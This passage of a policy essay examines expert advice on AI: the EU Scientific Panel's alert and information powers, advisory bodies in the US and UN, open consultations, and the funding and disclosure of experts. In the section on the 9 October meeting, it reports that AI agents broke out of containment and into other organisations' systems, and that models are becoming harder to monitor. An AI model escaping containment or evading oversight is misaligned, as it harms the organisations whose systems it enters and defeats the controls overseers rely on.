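The panel can issue a *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. An alert needs a simple majority of members, so 31 of the 60 must agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand documents, test the model, require the company to make changes, or close the alert without acting.

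The other power is to ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. A third of the members, 20 people, must authorise a *rapporteur*, the member in charge of a particular task, to make the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request is limited to what is necessary. The AI Office can still refuse after weighing the company's trade secrets, but it must give reasons.

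These thresholds limit what any one faction can do. The seven members from AI safety organisations would need 13 others to get a request for information as far as the AI Office, and 24 others to issue an alert. Members from outside the quota countries could not reach either number alone. The lower threshold for information requests is sensible, because a question burdens a company much less than an accusation does. The panel can also adopt a silence procedure, under which members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. That would make it much easier to reach 31 votes among people with other full-time jobs.

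Officials keep a good deal of control. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. However, members can prepare an alert without the Commission assigning it.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read the documents a company hands over. If the panel then votes on an alert based on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 people in the majority will not have seen them. They will have to trust three colleagues, much as senators have to trust a witness who has read test results that are too sensitive to publish. Companies have good reasons to want few readers, but this restriction may make the choice of rapporteur matter more than the composition of the panel.

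Senators who want to know about the newest models invite the people who build them. Under the Act, the Commission instead keeps those people off its panel and appoints independent scientists, who can request the companies' records through officials with the power to refuse. Whether this produces better advice depends on how often the officials approve the requests.

### The special meeting of 9 October

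The panel faced its first serious test after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting on models that had escaped control, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, opened the meeting. She told the panel that the AI Office, which had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, had already sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments they cannot break out of. Citing Euronews, Constantin adds that OpenAI and Anthropic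 had earlier volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

The panel therefore did not prompt the first requests, but its members have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, explain whether it had affected the EU, and describe what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, another subject on the panel's October agenda.

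Asking for every case is the right approach because a complete list would show how often such failures happen, which METR's investigation of a single incident could not. The questions are also the clearest example so far of the panel's expertise having a practical effect. But in its account, the Commission does not say which questions came from panel members and which from its own staff, and it mentions no qualified alert.

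On the day of the meeting, Virkkunen also said publicly that Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Constantin reports that some lawyers disagree, arguing that the Act exempts research and that the incidents happened while the companies were still testing their models. A panel chosen mainly for technical skill can explain how an agent got out of a test environment, but its few lawyers may be more useful than its many computer scientists in judging whether the law covers that test. A court may eventually have to settle the question.

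The Commission also gets technical advice from outside the panel. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired METR and other specialists to help officials recognise signs of models evading human oversight. METR has a paid role in European enforcement, and at least one person who has worked for it sits on the panel. If a few organisations do most of the world's independent testing, such overlap is hard to avoid. Officials may mistake the panel's agreement with METR for a second opinion when both views come partly from the same people.

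### A forum for interests, and chairs for a code

The Commission put the companies in a separate body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum. The forum has 174 members from business, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Some EU agencies, including those for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, have permanent seats, as do the organisations that write technical standards (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

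The forum acknowledges that its members have interests. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that they elected two co-chairs in November 2026. Neither comes from a frontier developer. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents "non-commercial views", and Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

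This division of labour is close to what Collins and Evans recommend, with experts in one group and people who have a stake in the outcome in another. It avoids the High-Level Expert Group's confusion, in which a company's representative and a professor of ethics were both listed as "experts" and had to agree on one text. The drawback is that the Scientific Panel can issue alerts, while the forum can only give opinions. At the forum's November meeting, members split into small groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, a small part of what 174 people from so many fields might have wanted to raise. A union that thinks an AI system is harming workers can tell the forum, but it would have to persuade the panel to issue an alert.

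The Commission used a third arrangement for the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Almost a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part in drafting it. In September 2024, the AI Office named 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, divided among four working groups. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies should govern themselves. Nearly everyone else could comment on a draft, but the chairs decided what went into the next one.

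Thirteen people therefore probably had more influence on the code than the other thousand put together. Zenner attributes much of the code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who had practical experience and put in "countless hours". How much time members can give may show who matters on an advisory body better than any membership list, since the person with time to write the draft usually shapes it most. This favours younger researchers and people whose employers will pay them to do the work.

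Four of the 13 now sit on the Scientific Panel: Bengio, Anderljung, Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know what the code was meant to achieve, which helps a regulator enforce it, but they are less well placed to notice faults in the code itself. Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, who are also on the panel, served earlier on the High-Level Expert Group. Karen Yeung, who advised the British human rights committee, was a member of that group too. European institutions have repeatedly appointed the same people, just as parliamentary committees repeatedly call the same witnesses.

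### Washington and the United Nations

American governments have been more willing to appoint the heads of AI companies. The table compares two American bodies with the UN and European scientific panels.

| Body | Members | Who chose them | Company members | Rule on ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | 15 | Senior members of congressional committees (12), government departments (3) | At least 4 | No ban |
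| US Homeland Security AI board, 2024 | 22 | Secretary of homeland security | 13 | No ban |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Permitted | Disclosure |
| EU Scientific Panel, 2026 | 60 | European Commission | None | No employees or contractors |

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop the technology for defence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold cloud computing, which the armed forces would need if they took the commission's advice to adopt AI faster.

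The commission's members knew how to build AI on a large scale, which few people outside the companies building it knew. Their recommendations went to the legislators who had appointed most of the members, and Congress put several into its annual defence laws. But the commission at first worked largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission was subject to the law on advisory committees, which required it to open its meetings and records.

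The AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in April 2024, had an even larger share of executives. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies, including Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Other executives came from an airline, an oil company and a weapons maker. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only member listed mainly as a university scientist. Four members came from civil rights groups and think tanks, including Maya Wiley, who had attended Schumer's first forum. The board also had a governor and a mayor.

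Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, defended the board's membership by saying that he wanted practical solutions more than theory. The board advised on the safe use of AI in services such as power and transport, and an airline has practical knowledge of its operations that academics lack. It is less clear why the heads of the leading AI developers should advise the government on what to expect of AI developers. In November 2024, after consulting the board, the department published a voluntary framework. The new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025, before the board could do more. The European panel has a basis in law, but advisers who serve at a minister's discretion can lose their positions when the minister leaves.

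President Trump's advisers have come largely from the technology business. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. An order that month made him and Michael Kratsios joint heads of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council's first members, whom Trump named in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The European panel's rule would exclude all three. Earlier presidents also chose science advisers who suited them, but they drew mostly on universities.

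The United Nations has tried to assemble a panel that governments everywhere will accept. In August 2025, its General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so neither the United States nor any one university can dominate. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Company employees may serve, but UN staff may not.

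The Assembly approved the 40 names in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. It held a briefing on the panel's work that June, and UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is an automatic record of it. Bengio is also a member of this panel. The panel's reports summarise the evidence without recommending policies. Unlike the European panel, it cannot demand a company's records through a regulator, so its members must rely on what companies publish or choose to tell them.

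The limit of two members per country has the same drawback as the European quotas, in a stronger form. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models, and the people who have studied those models closely are concentrated in a few places. A panel with at most two Americans and two Chinese members will include many people who have not studied them closely. But the panel has to advise countries that will use AI without building it, and a scientist from one of those countries may know more about how a model performs in a local language or a poorly equipped hospital. That knowledge is also expertise in Collins and Evans's sense, and neither of the American bodies had much of it.

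## Who answers open consultations, and whose answers count

People can answer an open consultation without being invited or appointed, so officials do most of their selecting afterwards, when they decide what to do with the replies. In early 2025 the American and British governments each closed a consultation on AI that had received more than 10,000 responses. A European Commission consultation on the AI Act, which closed in December 2024, received nearly 400.

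The White House wanted ideas for its AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The British government wanted views on whether developers should be able to train models on copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The European Commission asked how to interpret the AI Act's definition of an AI system and its list of banned practices. It opened that consultation in November 2024 (*Commission launches consultation on AI Act prohibitions and AI system definition*, 2024) and published an analysis of the replies in May 2025.

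### Framing the questions

British ministers offered four options: leave copyright law unchanged, require a licence in all cases, let developers mine any text and data, or let them do so unless the owner opts out. Ministers said they preferred the opt-out, which gave AI developers an early advantage but also gave musicians and writers a specific proposal to oppose. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the government later admitted it had been wrong to state a preference.

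The American request was more open. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it listed topics such as data centres, chips and procurement but let people write what they liked. Its stated purpose, according to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, was to ensure that burdensome requirements do not hamper private AI innovation. Anyone who wanted stricter rules could ask for them, but had to argue against that purpose.

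CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank that analysed the replies to the European questionnaire for the AI Office, warned that they came disproportionately from industry and technical respondents. The questionnaire had 88 questions, and a company lawyer who already has to apply the AI Act can answer them much more easily than someone whose employer has started using AI to monitor staff.

### Who replied

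| | US AI Action Plan | UK copyright and AI | EU definition and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | 5 weeks, to 15 March 2025 | 10 weeks, to 25 February 2025 | 4 weeks, to 11 December 2024 |
| Responses | 10,068 | 11,520 | Nearly 400 |
| Individuals | About 93% | A "significant number", including creators and performers | 5.74% |
| Business and other groups | 16 responses from large technology companies and 249 from smaller ones and investors | Mostly rights holders and creative industries, with fewer from technology | 47.2% from industry |

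The total for the European consultation comes from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC, 2025). It implies that only about 23 citizens replied, from an EU population of about 450 million.

Copyright explains most of the difference in scale. IFP, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the American comments for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It counted 9,313 from individuals, about 95 per cent of which concerned AI and copyright. Artists have professional networks and an obvious grievance, while few people feel as strongly about the legal definition of an AI system. In Britain, interested organisations also gave artists template letters, which more than 3,000 responses used.

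Open consultations, like Parliament's calls for written evidence, favour organisations with policy staff, but they also favour people mobilised by a campaign. Someone harmed by an AI system who belongs to neither group may never hear that a consultation is open.

The companies' requests differed. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the American submissions closely. OpenAI and Meta wanted lighter regulation, and OpenAI asked for federal law to override state rules. Anthropic said developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. IFP found that frontier developers as a group tended to avoid discussing ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

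### Sorting the replies

The British government promised that a person would read every response without the help of AI. About 80 officials read the responses, roughly 144 each. According to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they recorded the themes in each answer, whether it was positive or negative, and any more complex proposals.

The White House published the American comments, and at least two outside groups classified them with language models. The results depended heavily on the instructions each group wrote. IFP judged more than 90 per cent of the individual comments, or over 8,300, to be very short and without substance. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 of all 10,068 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One discarded comment was "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", which is brief but expresses a preference on a topic the government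 had named.

Carvão and colleagues put 9,318 comments under "civil society", a misleading label because the category includes individuals, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. They compared two language models, which assigned the same type of institution about 99 per cent of the time. But both models had the same instructions, so this consistency does not show that the category is sensible.

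This stage favours respondents who write in the form the sorter looks for. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain policy ideas, then extracted 4,784 recommendations. An organisation that listed seven numbered proposals could appear in the database seven times, while an illustrator who wrote two angry sentences was counted only as part of a percentage.

In its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission said that only answers in the online questionnaire would count towards the summary of replies. It set the same condition for its guidelines on high-risk systems. This rule treats respondents equally and keeps a company's long private letter out of the summary, but it also makes it harder to object that the Commission has asked the wrong questions.

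### What the governments did with the answers

In the British online survey, 88 per cent of respondents wanted compulsory licensing and 7 per cent wanted no change. Only 3 per cent chose the government's preferred opt-out, and 0.5 per cent the broad exception. The template letters do not explain this result. Even if a third of all responses were templates, and every one came through the survey and supported licensing, removing them would still leave licensing with about 81 per cent.

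In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped the opt-out as their preferred policy, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the industry. They did not adopt compulsory licensing either, which most respondents had wanted instead. The law stayed as it was, which only 7 per cent had asked for.

The consultation was only partly responsible for that success. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the opt-out, because they thought other countries' rules were looser. The two Houses of Parliament had disagreed over copyright in a data bill, and their compromise required the government to publish the report. Ministers also said they had limited evidence on how copyright affects AI, and their impact assessment put no monetary value on the costs and benefits. They had learned much more from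 the 11,520 responses about what people wanted than about what each option would cost.

Organisations had an advantage when the government chose whom to quote. In its passage on digital replicas (AI imitations of someone's voice or appearance), the report names the performers' union Equity, the British Film Institute, and the record companies Warner and Sony. The two companies had reported several thousand unauthorised voice clones, a figure an official could check. Individual performers appear only as "some performers". Much of the detailed work that followed the open consultation was not open to everyone. Officials had set up four technical working groups with more than 50 members from the creative industries, universities and technology companies.

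In Washington, the mass of individual comments had even less visible effect. IAPP compared the plan published in July 2025 with the 755 comments that did not come from individuals. Many organisations had asked for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business, and the plan included all three. It did not mention copyright, the main subject of the individual comments. It also left out a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which many organisations had wanted.

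A match between a comment and the plan is weak evidence of influence, since the administration already favoured building data centres and had issued orders on AI education. The respondents who most clearly benefited had asked for things the White House already wanted. IAPP also found that few organisations had raised "woke AI", which became a priority anyway.

The Commission says it used the European replies, among other sources, to write its guidelines. It issued the guidelines in February 2025 and published the CEPS analysis three months later, so outsiders could not compare the replies with the guidelines until the guidelines were finished.

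### Counting heads or judging content

Suppose 1,000 people send the same letter and one engineer sends a paper arguing that an opt-out cannot work technically. Under the British method, the letters add 1,000 responses to one side but only a few themes, while the paper adds one response and perhaps a dozen themes. A minister will see the campaign in the percentages but is more likely to notice the engineer's points by reading the list of arguments.

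The case for counting responses is strongest when the question is about values. An engineer's opinion deserves no extra weight, for example, on whether a novelist should be paid when a company trains a model on her book. Template letters also help people who cannot afford a lawyer, and someone who copies a letter can still sincerely support it. Companies also repeat their views when they respond both individually and through a trade association.

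But the people who reply are not a random sample. The 88 per cent figure shows that opponents of the opt-out were numerous and well organised, but it doesn't measure how much of the British public agreed with them. About 40 per cent of the individual American comments were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Language models now make it easy to write thousands of letters that all look different.

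On questions of fact, officials should judge responses by their content rather than their number. If an engineer is right that an opt-out cannot work, 1,000 letters supporting it do not change that. The risk is that officials take "substantive" to mean "written like a policy paper", which favours companies and think tanks. A musician who says that her commissions stopped after a client began using AI has offered evidence, even if she recommends nothing.

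The British government handled this reasonably. It published the overall percentages, said that they partly reflected the large response from creators, and reported that most technology respondents took the opposite view. If ministers want to know what the public thinks, a survey of a random sample would be much better than either method.

### Does public participation change the agenda?

Support for public participation has long been stronger in principle than in practical plans. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff analysed 63 documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had selected as important. A "policy window" is a moment when a recognised problem, a workable solution and political support come together. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and groups of people they mentioned.

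Experts appeared in 57 of the documents and the public in 46, but only 24 documents proposed engaging the public as a concrete policy, and only 13 treated public opinion as something to consider. Plans to involve experts from government and industry often specified roles, institutions and timetables, while plans for the public mostly aimed to educate people or win their trust. "The public" often included businesses that might comment on a proposed rule. Schiff concludes that experts still dominated the solutions.

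The documents are a good record of what officials intended, but not of whom they listened to in private. Most come from the executive branch. Schiff coded them alone, but the two kinds of plan differ enough in their level of detail that another coder would probably have noticed the difference too.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether public discussion affects what members of Congress talk about. The data were 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify tweets about innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition with other countries, then tested whether Congress tweeted more in weeks when the public did, using time-series models that allow for existing trends.

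The table gives the change in congressional tweets in a week when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week variation.

| Subject | Extra congressional tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

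The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, public discussion predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to ethics or competition. A second model, of effects over the following weeks, showed the same pattern.

Schiff tested whether the public would have special influence on ethics. The results do not support that idea, but they also do not show that Congress ignored the public on ethics. The estimates for ethics and innovation differ by only 0.2 tweets a week, well within their combined uncertainty. The percentages may also be somewhat too high, because they are based on an average of 6.66 congressional tweets a week. A total of 1,477 tweets over three years is more than nine a week, which would reduce the first increase to about 16 per cent.

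People who use the hashtag #AI are unrepresentative of the public, and probably include many who work in technology. A news story could have prompted both them and members of Congress to tweet, as Schiff acknowledges. A tweet from a member of Congress shows that the member or an aide was paying attention to AI, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Both studies use data from before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used a language model. The later consultations partly support the first study. Thousands of Americans responded, but the Action Plan left out their main concern, and the British government turned to working groups for the details. But the British response was large enough to help defeat a policy that ministers had openly preferred, which is more influence than one would expect from Schiff's documents.

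The consultations are harder to compare with the Twitter study. Artists who fear for their income are making an economic argument, but Schiff's keywords were meant to find arguments about growth and innovation. The alarm in Congress after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits Schiff's pattern less well, because it was about extinction, not economic growth. However, it is only one episode, and it began with an insider's warning.

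## Who pays the experts, and what they must disclose

Officials who read consultation responses can usually guess why a record company or a chipmaker took part. The interests of a professor or a think-tank analyst are harder to see, because a listed affiliation identifies the expert's employer but not necessarily who pays for the work.

An expert's listed affiliation can leave out four kinds of financial tie. An expert listed under a university may also earn fees from an AI company or own its shares. A company grant may pay for a scholar's post or research. A foundation may fund the think tank that employs a witness. A company or foundation may also pay for a fellowship that places a specialist in a legislator's office for a year or two. Fellows do not appear on witness lists but, like other aides, they may suggest witnesses and draft questions.

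### Technology companies and their academics

The best-known complaint about research grants concerns Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to EUobserver, Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab he headed. He declared direct funding from Google and Facebook in a paper on AI principles published while he was in the group. In 2019 he joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it.

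Floridi replied that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Andrea Renda, another member, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. He said the company had no part in choosing him and had never interfered. Renda also worked at CEPS, the Brussels think tank, where Google, Facebook and Microsoft each paid €15,000 a year for membership. CEPS's *Independence of research* puts the limit for any one corporate donor at 2.5 per cent of the think tank's income, so CEPS could afford to lose any one of them.

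American legislators meet academics with similar ties. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* lists the guests at a closed roundtable on AI that Representative Ro Khanna held in February 2024. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had worked at Google and helped run a Stanford institute that Google and Microsoft support. The institute also trains congressional aides at an annual boot camp, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

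In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked more broadly at how companies influence American AI policy. They count a policy as regulatory capture only if companies influenced policymakers and the resulting policy harms the public interest, so a good law that companies lobbied for does not qualify.

Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional aide, five academics and researchers, and people from ten civil society organisations, four of them European. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of possible routes to influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

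| Route | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and dinners, testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for technical or social prestige | 7 |
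| Media capture | Influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |

These counts measure what informed outsiders worry about, not how often companies use each route or how well it works. A company lobbyist might have answered quite differently. Even so, most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. Most feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger that Ng and Casado stressed to senators.

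One interviewee recalled that Chuck Schumer's top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was the only company with two representatives at the first Insight Forum. Schumer would surely have invited Microsoft anyway, so its presence doesn't show that the connection gave it influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed than Wei and colleagues and report 249 instances of capture mechanisms, though these instances don't prove that the mechanisms changed policy.

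Wei was a fellow at RAND, a large research institute, and the study acknowledges funding from "gifts from RAND supporters". The study covers only influence by companies. RAND's own donors are part of the dispute about philanthropy.

### AI safety philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

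The money for the fellows went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Schumer's three partners in the Insight Forums, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who came straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such posts.

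Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that Congress consults. It had given $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and, in the spring of 2023, more than $15 million to RAND for work on AI and biosecurity. Experts from both testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of RAND's Jeff Alstott and others had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". Someone reading a witness list would have seen the names of both institutions but not that they shared a donor.

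Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had attended an Insight Forum, feared that the network would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought it might promote a licensing system that only a few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could comply with. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. One of Open Philanthropy's staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, had just become one of five members of a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

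The organisations denied having conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy said the OpenAI grant had supported safety work and bought no shares, and that licensing would burden the richest developers most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" and said no donor could influence its findings. The Georgetown centre said it had complete control of its research and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, said it took no institutional positions on policy.

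Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

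Two months later, Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, described a similar programme partly funded by technology companies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the funding. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised Microsoft and OpenAI. The association said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they were placed.

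The two programmes overlapped. Horizon gave the association $150,000 for its fellows, and Heinrich and Rounds both had a fellow from each. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to both programmes, arguing that fellows should not help write laws in which their funders have an interest.

Horizon has survived the controversy. In the summer of 2026 it was recruiting fellows to start work in 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A Rutgers notice lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Horizon's advertisement for the previous year's cohort, on the jobs site Rise, says the host organisation directs a fellow's work.

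Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The largest gifts in 2024 came through the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage charitable accounts for other people, so the filings do not identify the original donors. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to the grants site fundsforNGOs, but a senator who hosts one of its fellows may still want to know who the donors are.

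### Changed advice, or agreement?

If an expert switched position after a grant, or a funder sent instructions, that would be good evidence that money had changed the expert's advice. So would a consistent gap between funded and unfunded experts who had started with similar views. Neither EUobserver nor Politico reported any such evidence.

Floridi's record shows how hard it is to tell whether industry money influences an expert's advice. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that a draft of the European guidelines had a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people. Floridi and Virginia Dignum, another ethicist, thought it went too far, and the section disappeared. Companies may have been pleased, but Floridi had already called such scenarios implausible in a 2016 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, before he joined the group. However, the essay doesn't rule out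 industry influence, because he had served on another Google advisory council in 2014. The digital rights group Access Now took technology money and plainly went against its funders' wishes by pushing for regulation and red lines.

The evidence about Open Philanthropy is just as inconclusive. Alstott sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional aides in April 2023, the same month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study risks from advanced AI. Despite the suspicious timing, he probably didn't need a grant to persuade him. Politico describes him as a well-known effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible and often gives priority to preventing AI catastrophe. Blumenthal could have got the idea of licensing from his Horizon fellow, but he had also heard it from Altman and Marcus in an open hearing. Anthropic's Jack Clark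 opposed licensing that June, which makes it less likely that the whole network was serving Anthropic.

Funding can change the advice legislators get without changing any expert's opinion. Suppose ten specialists worry mainly about catastrophe and ten mainly about discrimination, and a foundation pays for eight from the first group to work in Washington. A senator looking for help will then probably meet someone from that group.

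There is better evidence that funding goes to people who already agree with the funder. Mohamed Abdalla, a Toronto researcher who has compared technology companies' lobbying with the tobacco industry's, told EUobserver that academics critical of the companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund. A former congressional aide told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already sincerely agree with them, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. They can do this through professorships, advisory posts or paid time off teaching. Open Philanthropy's 2022 document suggests that the organization was also looking partly for people who shared its interests.

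Both complaints are therefore fairly convincing about who gets heard, but they offer only weak evidence that money changed anyone's views. Russell's remark about guests with a financial interest who put their p(doom) at zero has the same weakness, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. A company has a clearer motive than a foundation because weak rules can save it money. That justifies more suspicion of company funding, but a sincere philanthropist who is wrong can mislead Congress just as badly.

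### What witnesses have to declare

The main American disclosure rule applies only in the House of Representatives. Witnesses who do not work for a government must complete the House's *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* and attach a curriculum vitae. They must state whether they represent themselves or an organisation, and list any relevant federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments that they or the organisation received in the past 36 months. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that in January 2021 the House added a question about fiduciary roles, such as director or adviser, in any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject.

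The form mostly covers government money, although most of the disputes over AI experts concern private funding. A professor must declare a relevant grant from the National Science Foundation but not a larger one from Google.

| Tie | Must a House witness declare it? |
|---|---|
| Seat on an AI company's board or advisory council | Yes |
| Relevant federal research grant | Yes |
| Shares in an AI company | No |
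| Research grant from an AI company | No |
| Foundation grant to the witness's think tank | No |
| Outside funding for a fellow on the committee's staff | No |

A witness could therefore answer every question truthfully without revealing financial ties that bear on her testimony. For example, a computer scientist might own $200,000 of Nvidia shares, run her laboratory on a grant from Google and work part-time for a think tank funded by a foundation. If she ticks "self" to show that she is testifying on her own behalf, has no board seat or government funding to report, and attaches a list of her degrees and publications, she would look to members like an independent academic.

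Witnesses who tick "self" can also leave their institution's foreign funding off the form. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* notes that the rule covered an institution's funding only if the witness represented the institution and the money related to the hearing's subject. In 2021 Representative Jim Banks proposed that witnesses list their think tank's foreign government donors even when testifying as individuals, according to Axios' *First look* (2021).

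Witnesses do not always declare what the form covers. The Investigative Reporting Workshop, a journalism centre, looked at a May 2019 hearing on Chinese influence in Europe where four people from think tanks testified. Three of the think tanks had received money from European countries with an apparent interest in the subject, but only two witnesses disclosed it. While compiling a database of the forms, the Workshop also found some under the wrong witness's name and others updated long after the hearing.

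The Senate, which held many of the best-known AI hearings, has no chamber-wide form of this kind. Its committees and individual senators can ask witnesses to disclose more. Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI, for example, came up in May 2023 only because Senator John Kennedy asked about his pay.

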